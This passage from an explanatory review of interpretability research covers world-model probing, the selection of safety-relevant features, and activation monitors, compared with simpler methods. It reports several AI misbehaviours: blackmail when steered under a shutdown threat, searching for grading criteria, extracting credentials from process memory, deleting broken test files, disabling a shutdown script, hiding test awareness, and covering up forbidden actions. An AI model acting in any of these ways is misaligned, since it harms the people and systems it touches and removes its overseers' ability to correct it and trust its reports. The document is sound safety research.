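In most of the remaining cases, random sampling had picked a move with a tiny probability. Strengthening the true signal also removed 56% of the probability on illegal turns in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption. When the researchers instead weakened the signal and added noise in states where the model had the right position, it began to make illegal turns.

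Position errors may also explain why the reconstructed map looked worse than the control. Suppose the taxi is at A but the model continues as if it were at C. To fit the rest of the route, the reconstruction algorithm has to add a street from A to one of C's neighbours. Randomly relabelling a move doesn't produce this pattern, so the control rules out isolated mislabelled moves as the explanation, but not the possibility that the model has a correct map and is wrong about where the taxi is.

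### Detours and compression again

Repeated detours, rather than the surprise of any single one, caused TaxiGPT's failures on the detour test. A single forced move disrupted the model's position signal no more than its own choices did. At 75% adversarial detours, the forced moves kept sending the taxi away from its goal, until it was on an unlikely route and still far from the goal late in the ride. The model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of these rides, with the same types of failure as in the stress test.

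The compression test does not measure whether the model recognises that two routes end in the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes encoded the same, correct intersection. When the researchers kept pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest.

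Long continuations make the test hard to pass because a single bad move fails the pair. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 moves, so if each move independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, only about 8% of pairs would pass. A bad model can also score well by accepting the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in its training, a smaller model scored 0.40 although only 1.8% of its stress-test rides stayed on real streets.

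As a last check, the researchers added the true intersection's direction to the stream after every move:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides reaching the goal despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This repair prevented about two thirds of the failures in the stress test but only about a quarter of those in the detour test, so a weak position signal at that layer can't be the whole explanation. The repair shows that the model can use its map when the position is clear, but it can't make the model dependable on its own, because someone outside the model has to know where the taxi is.

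### Who was right about Manhattan?

Beckmann and colleagues have shown that TaxiGPT's tangled routes don't imply a tangled internal map. A model that loses track of its position on a good map can make similar mistakes to a model with a bad map, and outputs alone didn't distinguish the two. The edits to position and compass are strong evidence because they changed the route as predicted.

They haven't shown that TaxiGPT navigates reliably, which is what Vafa and colleagues require. By their definition, a model recovers the world only if it accepts exactly the sequences that are possible there, and TaxiGPT fails this standard whatever its activations contain. Whether the model has a bad map or uses a good one badly makes little difference to a passenger, but it matters a lot to someone trying to fix the model. If the map is good, the remedy may be more training on long, unusual trips instead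 of a new way to learn the streets.

The original verdict also holds up better for the shortest-path models, which produced the drop at 1% detours. The method that let Beckmann and colleagues reliably identify 99.6% of intersections in TaxiGPT identified only 13% and 17% in these models, and their street probes were right 24% and 12% of the time. A trained probe read the position much better in the model without traffic, but even the best edits to its position changed the next move as intended in only about a third of cases. Both models still had a working goal compass, so a model can track the direction of its goal without a good map.

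The training routes probably explain much of the difference. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found the same divide in transformers trained on small grids. They erased the activations for all past directions and tested whether the model could still complete a loop. The model trained on random walks failed when they did this in early layers but succeeded every time from layer 8 on, so by then it had stored its position elsewhere. Models trained on shortest paths depended on the past directions throughout the network. Othello fits the pattern too, since in tests by Vafa and colleagues the model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.

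Other researchers still use the Manhattan tests. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applies them to models trained on shortest paths, where models with low scores do seem to have poor maps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) limits the test trips to distances within the training range, so that a failure to plan a long trip doesn't count against the map.

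### Planets without gravity?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, made a related argument about physics. They trained a transformer on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then tested whether it would apply Newton's law of gravity,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

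to a new task. They fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true value at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

On a larger set of simulated systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered the correct law from a simple predictor given the true masses and positions.

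A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, which the model would need to calculate the force, so the researchers included two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

The defence that worked for TaxiGPT only partly works here. Vafa and colleagues measured what the model learns from a few new examples. Their result would still hold if the model had an accurate representation of forces but fine-tuning failed to use it. Such a representation would refute only the stronger conclusion that the model contains nothing but piecemeal heuristics. They chose not to examine the model's internal mechanisms, partly because these may not reflect how it behaves on new data.

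In their Othello experiments, they gave boards random labels, fine-tuned models on 100 examples, and checked whether different move orders leading to the same board got the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better than an untrained one, scoring 0.70 against 0.71. Yet probes and edits have shown that a similar transformer represents the board. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. They took this as a sign that models group boards by legal moves instead of representing each one. TaxiGPT also groups intersections by legal moves but still tells them apart, so the grouping alone doesn't show that a world model is missing.

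The first look inside the orbit model was less favourable. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the released network, which divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate embedding for each. A linear fit recovered the coordinates from these embeddings with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without accurate positions can't calculate distances, let alone gravity. But they tested only a linear fit to the embeddings. A model that predicts orbits so precisely must represent positions finely in some form, perhaps in later layers.

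They also trained new transformers on a simpler version of the task, with continuous coordinates and noise added to the input. With 100 positions as context, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but recovered the forces less well, at about 0.9. With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the $R^2$ for forces rose to about 0.999. A transformer can therefore predict orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did, using a compact model that contains no law of gravity. It is unknown whether the original network does this, and the evidence that the new transformers do comes only from probes, not interventions.

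## How are the components that matter for safety picked out?

Finding a world model doesn't settle whether a model is safe, because an accurate world model can serve bad goals as well as good ones. The programme's last task is to find the components that matter for safety. The forum post behind the programme, under the heading *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, doesn't explain how a language model agent would recognise them.

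Researchers have used five criteria, which apply to neurons as well as to transcoder features:

| A component matters if... | How to check |
|---|---|
| its label sounds dangerous | Read the label and the texts that activate the component most |
| it is active during bad behaviour | Record activations while the model misbehaves |
| changing it changes the behaviour | Steer or ablate it, then grade the new outputs |
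| it feeds components that act | List the later components it influences most |
| it changed in the training that caused the problem | Compare activations before and after that training |

The criteria often disagree. Labels are the cheapest to check and the least reliable.

### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two transcoder features that looked almost the same. Both were active on the same token, responded to code involving the colour green, and promoted words related to green. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A had no effect.

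Feature A mostly affects later features for hex codes, the strings such as 00FF00 that web pages use for colours. Feature B affects later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". If that is the only difference, A should matter when the question is about the code. Suppressing A did change the model's answer when it was asked for the hex value of green, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

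Labels tend to miss the difference between detecting an input and promoting an output because they come mainly from the texts that activate a feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features on both roles and found that few scored high on both. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering became two to three times as effective.

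To list what a feature influences, Goel and colleagues started from the virtual weights between features and adjusted them for how often the two features are active together, to reduce the influence of interference weights. They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates from most to least likely. The score is

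$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

A score of 0.457 means that the right feature ranked 2.4 on average in a group of four, and 0.355 means that it ranked 2.1. Guessing would give 2.5. Downstream features therefore helped a little in this small sample. Each group consisted of similar features, so the usual descriptions were bound to do badly, but an auditor often has to choose among similar features too.

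Goel and colleagues ran into this problem in a blackmail test, where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several candidate features related to desperation, one influenced features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others influenced features for discussing it. Amplifying the first made the model resort to blackmail, but amplifying any of the others had no effect. Selecting features by the label "desperation" would have flagged them all. The experiment doesn't show that Haiku would ever activate the first feature that strongly without intervention.

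### Active during bad behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring a model in training through its feature activations. The researchers chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set.

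Such a threshold produces many false alarms. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. A system built on Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

Some of the remaining cases were real. A feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade it and eventually found them. In another case, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model emptied some files instead of deleting them. Because of a bug, it had no tool for deleting files, and emptying them was a valid solution. Anthropic still considered it risky to train on this episode, because doing so might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

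Activity alone also doesn't show whether a feature promotes a behaviour or suppresses it. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

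If this feature drove the search, suppressing it should reduce the searching and amplifying it should increase it. If it worked as a warning, the reverse should happen. In Anthropic's experiment, both changes reduced the searching. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider looking in the memory and worked on the task in ordinary ways. With the feature amplified, it often called the task unsafe and refused. So suppressing this feature did not make the model more aggressive, though its label might raise that fear.

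Some made-up numbers show how both can happen. Suppose the model searches if it thinks of searching and doesn't refuse:

| Feature | Thinks of searching | Then refuses | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Unchanged | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| Slightly amplified | 95% | 10% | 86% |
| Strongly amplified | 95% | 90% | 10% |

Anthropic explains its results in much the same way. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, and the representation of badness leads to refusal when the feature is strongly amplified. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, while stronger amplification led to refusals. An experiment at a single strength could therefore make the feature appear either to promote the bad action or to prevent it, so researchers need to try a range of strengths, both amplifying and suppressing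 the feature.

A direction's label can mislead someone trying to make a model safer. Anthropic also steered an early version of the model with directions for emotions, on tasks where it had taken destructive actions such as deleting files without permission. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made such actions more common, although someone choosing by label would probably have amplified "peaceful" to make the model safer. Directions for frustration and paranoia made destructive actions rarer. These negative emotions made the model stop to think more often, which usually made it more careful.

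### Before and after fine-tuning

When a round of training causes a problem, researchers can look for components that changed during it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) uses this approach to study a failure in GPT-4o. If the model is fine-tuned on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, it starts to give malicious answers on other subjects too. When a user asked such a model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

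The OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features in a middle layer. Steering the model with every feature would have taken too much compute, so they kept the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most. They amplified each of these in the original model and graded its answers. Ten features stood out for causing malicious answers while leaving the model mostly coherent. Suppressing these ten made the fine-tuned models less malicious.

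The strongest of the ten features activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the toxic persona feature. It ranked only tenth by rise in activation, and none of the nine features above it made the final list, so a large rise in activation is a weak sign of a large effect. The labels would also have been a poor guide, because the final list includes features for understatement and first-person narrative, which few people would pick out as dangerous.

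The researchers think the original model had learned many characters from its training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including the rest of its behaviour. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) also found features in Llama and Qwen that were more active in the misaligned versions.

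But the features that change most need not include those with the most influence, and the first step may discard the real causes before anyone tests them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced that step with an estimate of each feature's effect on a particular answer. For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, it is

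$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ the activation and $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how a small change in the activation affects the loss, which is low when the answer is likely. Suppose moving the activation one unit along the feature's direction lowers the loss on a malicious answer by 0.3, and the activation is 3 units above its average in that direction. The score is then $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by roughly 0.9. A feature with a much larger gradient could have caused the answer, but it scores 0 if it is already at its average, because resetting it would change nothing.

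They subtracted each feature's score for a harmless answer by the same model to the same prompt, then averaged the differences over 35 such pairs. The 100 features with the highest scores included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest change in activation. The method also needs only one model, so it works when there is no earlier version to compare it with.

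The same feature was also the top one for a second problem, in which a model endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Amplifying it increased malicious answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than amplifying any other feature tested did. The web texts that activated it most were long political arguments, and only steering revealed that it made the model's answers provocative and aggressive.

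Some features that matter for safety become less active during the bad fine-tuning, so a search for increases alone misses them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The one that fell furthest is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies, and restoring it cut the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model. Yet suppressing such features in the original model often did little to make it malicious. They seem to be only part of what holds back the malicious character, so a test that only tried to make the original model malicious would have missed them.

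Fine-tuning on medical advice also changes features that are only about medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) filters these out by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. If a feature for medication rises by 2.0 in both models, the difference is zero, but if a feature for cruelty rises by 1.5 in the misaligned model and 0.1 in the other, the difference is 1.4. A person then picks features by reading their explanations, so the method still has the weakness of relying on labels.

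A feature found in a misaligned model might also be a by-product of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares its interventions with random sets of directions of the same size.

### Knowing the answer and withholding it

In the persona studies, the model's character changed, but a model can also use the same knowledge differently from one prompt to the next. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the user first announced a plan to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. A model that reliably withheld the right answer would have scored close to zero.

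On 93% of the questions, the feature for a correct answer was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model still represented which option was correct. But with the harmful announcement, the attention heads that normally pick out the option with that feature attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one.

Goel and colleagues traced this to a feature that is active when the model refuses a request and offers something else. The feature lowers the heads' attention to text that activates features for harm. For the refusal feature and one of these harm features, the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the feature for a correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the input to a subset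 of middle-layer heads worked equally well. This is good evidence that the feature causes the wrong answers.

Monitoring only the correct-answer feature would reveal little wrong here, because it mostly stays on the right option. Monitoring only the refusal feature would show that the model is withholding something, but not whether it has identified the right answer. A monitor that reads both can distinguish withholding from error. When A is right and the model answers B, it may be withholding the answer if the correct-answer feature is on A, and is probably mistaken if the feature is on B. The output is the same in both cases, but they call for different remedies.

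When early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules, features for rule violations and security risks were often active, so representing an action as forbidden didn't reliably stop the model from taking it. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion about the later Mythos 5. Representations of being tested also affect some behaviours more than others. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions for these representations in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, but its tendency to seek power hardly changed.

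This complicates the forum post's plan to leave harmless parts of the world model in summary form. A model's knowledge of where a company stores its passwords is useful both for fixing a login system and for breaking into one. Whether it matters for safety depends on which components read it and what they do with it, so a summary would have to record both. TaxiGPT's map and goal compass were divided in this way.

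### What selection can miss

Most tests change one component at a time, so they miss backup components, such as the attention head in the Llama circuit for sums. If either of two features is enough to make a model conceal a mistake, each looks irrelevant when suppressed alone, although suppressing both would stop the behaviour. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, because even a shortlist of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* treats backups as expected when a network learns similar heuristics at the same time.

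The effect may also come from many small heuristics. If 200 of them each raise the logit of a harmful action by 0.02, together they raise it by 4, which multiplies the odds of the action by about 55. Each one alone multiplies the odds by only 1.02, which is too small a change to notice in a few hundred graded answers. The forum post says that this kind of distributed computation is probably the main obstacle to its approach.

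Researchers suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku gathers evidence of harm across many layers before its refusal feature uses it. Suppressing a single harm feature on the right answer did not consistently undo the effect of the user's announcement. Amplifying that feature on the wrong answer, so that this option seemed more harmful too, raised accuracy to 81%, but required steering more layers, and earlier ones, than for refusal. Refusal was easier to find and change, but that doesn't make it more important to the mechanism than harm detection.

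One partial remedy is to include features similar to the selected one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking only the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Features close to a probe's direction tended to steer the behaviour about equally well, which suggests also including the fragments that feature splitting produces.

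Ranking components can't reveal one that the decomposition lacks. In one training episode, Mythos Preview was told not to modify the test files, but deleted one that its changes had broken. A tool was used to put the model's activations into words, and its descriptions repeatedly referred to how a grader might view the deletion. The researchers found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader, and suspect that their autoencoder was too small to have learned one. They didn't test whether this apparent awareness influenced the deletion.

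A component can also look inactive or harmless because the test inputs never require it. Feature A seemed to do nothing until someone asked for a hex code. Wang and colleagues could grade malicious answers because they already knew about the problem and had prompts that triggered it. They also ranked features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona feature still came in the top 100. But they needed the known behaviour to test what the features did.

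A selected feature can sometimes reveal a problem before tests do. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Malicious answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code, the two subjects tested. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

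The warning may not stay reliable as training continues. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later training of Mythos Preview, and that changes in activation had no clear relation to the effects of steering. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data explained a bad behaviour better, by finding examples that had rewarded it. Features selected on one version of a model therefore need testing again on the next.

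Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as a coding agent. In some tests, it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It found no coherent harmful goals. The most worrying behaviours appeared only later, when staff were using the model, partly because the tests included too few long sessions. Until then, researchers had no transcripts of those behaviours that they could use to look for the components responsible.

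## Does decomposition help safety work more than simpler methods?

A plain text search of the training data sometimes explained Mythos Preview's bad behaviour better than its features did. Text search is one of several cheap rivals to decomposition:

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model why it acted | Access to its outputs | The model may give a false explanation |
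| Reading its written reasoning | The reasoning text | The model may not write down what drove the decision |
| Training a text classifier | Labelled examples | It detects only what the examples cover |
| Training a probe or finding a steering vector | Activations and contrasting examples | It covers only concepts that someone thought to look for |

Decomposition takes much more work than any of these, so it has to do something that they can't, or do it better.

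### What DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why the team then gave them lower priority. The team first judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a lower error would allow researchers to do. The team learned much more once it tried to use autoencoders on specific tasks.

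One such use was detecting a property in unfamiliar text. An ordinary probe can rely on any pattern that separates its training examples. If the harmful requests in the training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the probe may partly measure length. Probes limited to a few readable features mostly did not generalise better, although the team had predicted that they would because they would avoid such accidental patterns. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, or making a model forget a subject.

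The probe result is more damaging because robustness was one of the main practical benefits that readable features seemed to offer. Feature splitting may partly explain the result. If an autoencoder divides "harmful request" among fifty narrow features, a probe that uses five of them will miss many cases.

The team still found autoencoders useful when it didn't know what to look for. The autoencoders revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and helped researchers discover a hidden goal and signs of planning. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends them for coming up with unexpected hypotheses. He says they work less well than probes and steering vectors for detecting or changing a concept that researchers can already name.

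Nanda's main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them. Researchers computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. According to Nanda, a single pair of prompts was enough to find the direction, and the DeepMind post adds that autoencoders did not beat this method. The subtraction may have changed more than the model's recognition of tests, so 8% is only a rough estimate of how often it misbehaves with real users. But the experiment showed that the 0% rate was wrong without decomposing the model.

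### Trying the simplest method first

The DeepMind team now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable task on today's models to stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

They followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal, and its instructions said that it would be shut down if it requested the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not examine its activations.

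Changing the prompt experimentally gave good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour. The approach worked because the model's written reasoning pointed to the right cause, which would not happen with a model that conceals its reasons.

A stand-in task can also mislead. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. They recommend checking regularly for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their post, objects that they don't explain when or how a researcher would notice that a task no longer tracks the real goal.

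Other critics think the approach will crowd out basic science. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between the pragmatic camp and an ambitious one, which wants to understand neural networks fully from the bottom up. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world, and that having to consider only plans they expected to succeed within ten years would have strained them. Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected research and that part of the field should pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how large that part should be. But they claim that too many researchers already do such work because they enjoy it.

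### Pando's 720 hidden rules

Tools that inspect a model's internals should be most useful when the model's explanation of its behaviour is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues) tested this with 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of the input's ten fields.

One set of models decides whether a request violates a safety policy. A model's rule might be to answer "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and a third to explain them falsely, and gave the rest no training in explanation. A false explanation might cite an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score, none of which affects the decision.

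The task is to predict a model's decisions. GPT-5.1 sees ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and writes down its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that guess to 90 new inputs. These are the average accuracies:

| What GPT-5.1 saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
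| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient scores | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graph | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradient scores measure how much a small change to each field would affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no". RelP (relevance patching) refines this method. Neither requires decomposing the model.

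When a model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best. Otherwise, the two gradient methods helped slightly. Without explanations, adding RelP to the ten decisions made about four more of the 90 predictions correct. Autoencoders, attribution graphs and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let $A_0$ be the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the observed decisions and the model's explanation, and $A_1$ the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

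$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

where $I$ is how much the tool's output adds, in nats, to what one already knows about the model's decision on a new input. If it adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives away the whole rule, the tool adds nothing. A study that reports a success for an internal tool therefore needs to check whether somebody could have got the same answer by asking the model.

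In a subset of the models, Zhong and colleagues found that the tools' scores for a field depended on different things. Whether the field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. It explained only 2% of the variation in logit lens scores, while the name alone explained 47%. So the logit lens may show "oversight" strongly in every model because the prompt mentions oversight, whether or not the model uses it. Scores from autoencoder features were no better than chance at identifying the fields a rule used. Goel and colleagues had a similar problem with their two features for "green".

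RelP's accuracy understates how well it found the right fields. Its F1 score for naming the fields was 78.4% without explanations, compared with 61.6% for the ten decisions alone. GPT-5.1 often identified the fields that mattered but not the exact thresholds. When rules used four fields, no method in the table exceeded about 61% accuracy.

A simple program that didn't use the models' internals nearly matched RelP on the models that gave false explanations. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and took a vote among them. It was right 78.5% of the time on the models with false explanations and 77.1% of the time on the models without explanations. The program assumed that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model couldn't do. Still, knowing the rule's form helped about as much as examining the internals when explanations were false, and less than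 half as much when there were no explanations.

The benchmark is also somewhat unfair to decomposition. GPT-5.1 received a fixed printout and couldn't suppress features to test their effects, although such interventions have provided the best evidence for attribution graphs. The autoencoders and transcoders came from an existing collection for Gemma 2, so their training didn't include the 720 hidden rules. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. Their argument is reasonable for finding which known inputs drive a decision, but it applies less to finding something unexpected, because the ten fields were known from the start.

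### Neurons as tools that need no labels

Using a model's own neurons avoids the large amount of extra training that autoencoders and transcoders need. In their second post on the neuron basis, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with simpler methods and with trained ones on open-weight models. They picked neurons using a Claude agent or a similarity search, based on the passages that most activate each neuron, its automatically generated description, and the words it promotes according to the J-lens.

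The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful before anyone has collected enough labelled examples to train a classifier, such as when a new kind of misuse has just appeared.

For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This supports using neurons as components, since it suggests that their outputs have the expected effect. The practical gain is smaller because a steering vector can take very little work to make, like the one made for Sonnet 4.5 from a single pair of prompts.

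Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately given these fine-tuned models a problem, such as a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger) or emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Some of the auditing methods needed only the weights, so the auditor didn't have to guess which prompt would trigger the behaviour. But each model had one planted problem. A commercial model changes in thousands of ways during training, most of them intended, and the auditor would have to find the bad change among them.

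After unlearning, a model that used to pass an exam on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge may do no better than guessing. The score doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge or still has it and fails to use it when the subject comes up. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through various unlearning methods and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. Some seemed to work much like a backdoor. This matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights, since hidden knowledge may come back. Examining neurons helped explain how the methods lower the score, which a classifier for harmful text wasn't designed to do.

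### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team did more than any other to develop the attribution graph. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey, who led the work on the Dallas example, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had moved substantially over the previous year towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

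Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. They also have to explain their findings to the public, and they usually can't wait for a complete account of the model. The team also wants to predict how a round of training will affect a model's alignment.

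The natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into text, suits these aims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this, and confirmed their findings with other methods. On a benchmark where an agent has to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

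*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that such tools fail as both science and engineering, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and because the text can describe thoughts the model never had. The first complaint is correct, and the second is a good reason to check the text against other evidence, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. But beating the baselines on an auditing benchmark is an engineering success. The essay's broader concern is that interpretability now has to compete with simpler methods by the standards used to judge those methods, so work survives if it improves a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model.

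### The case for continuing

Supporters of decomposition can cite the same decline in written reasoning, but it supports any method of looking inside models, including probes and natural language autoencoders. The evidence for the decline is good, since two companies have reported it in their newest models. As written reasoning declines, methods like the one that explained Gemini's shutdown behaviour will work less often. Anthropic treats this as a reason to monitor activations, not to finish decomposing the model.

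A second argument is that AI systems now do much of the work, so tasks that were hopeless for people may become feasible. Cammarata wants AI agents to study neurons and circuits directly and run very large numbers of experiments on them. The cost of labeling neurons has fallen. For example, describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cost $21,000. There is less evidence that cheaper experiments lead to better methods.

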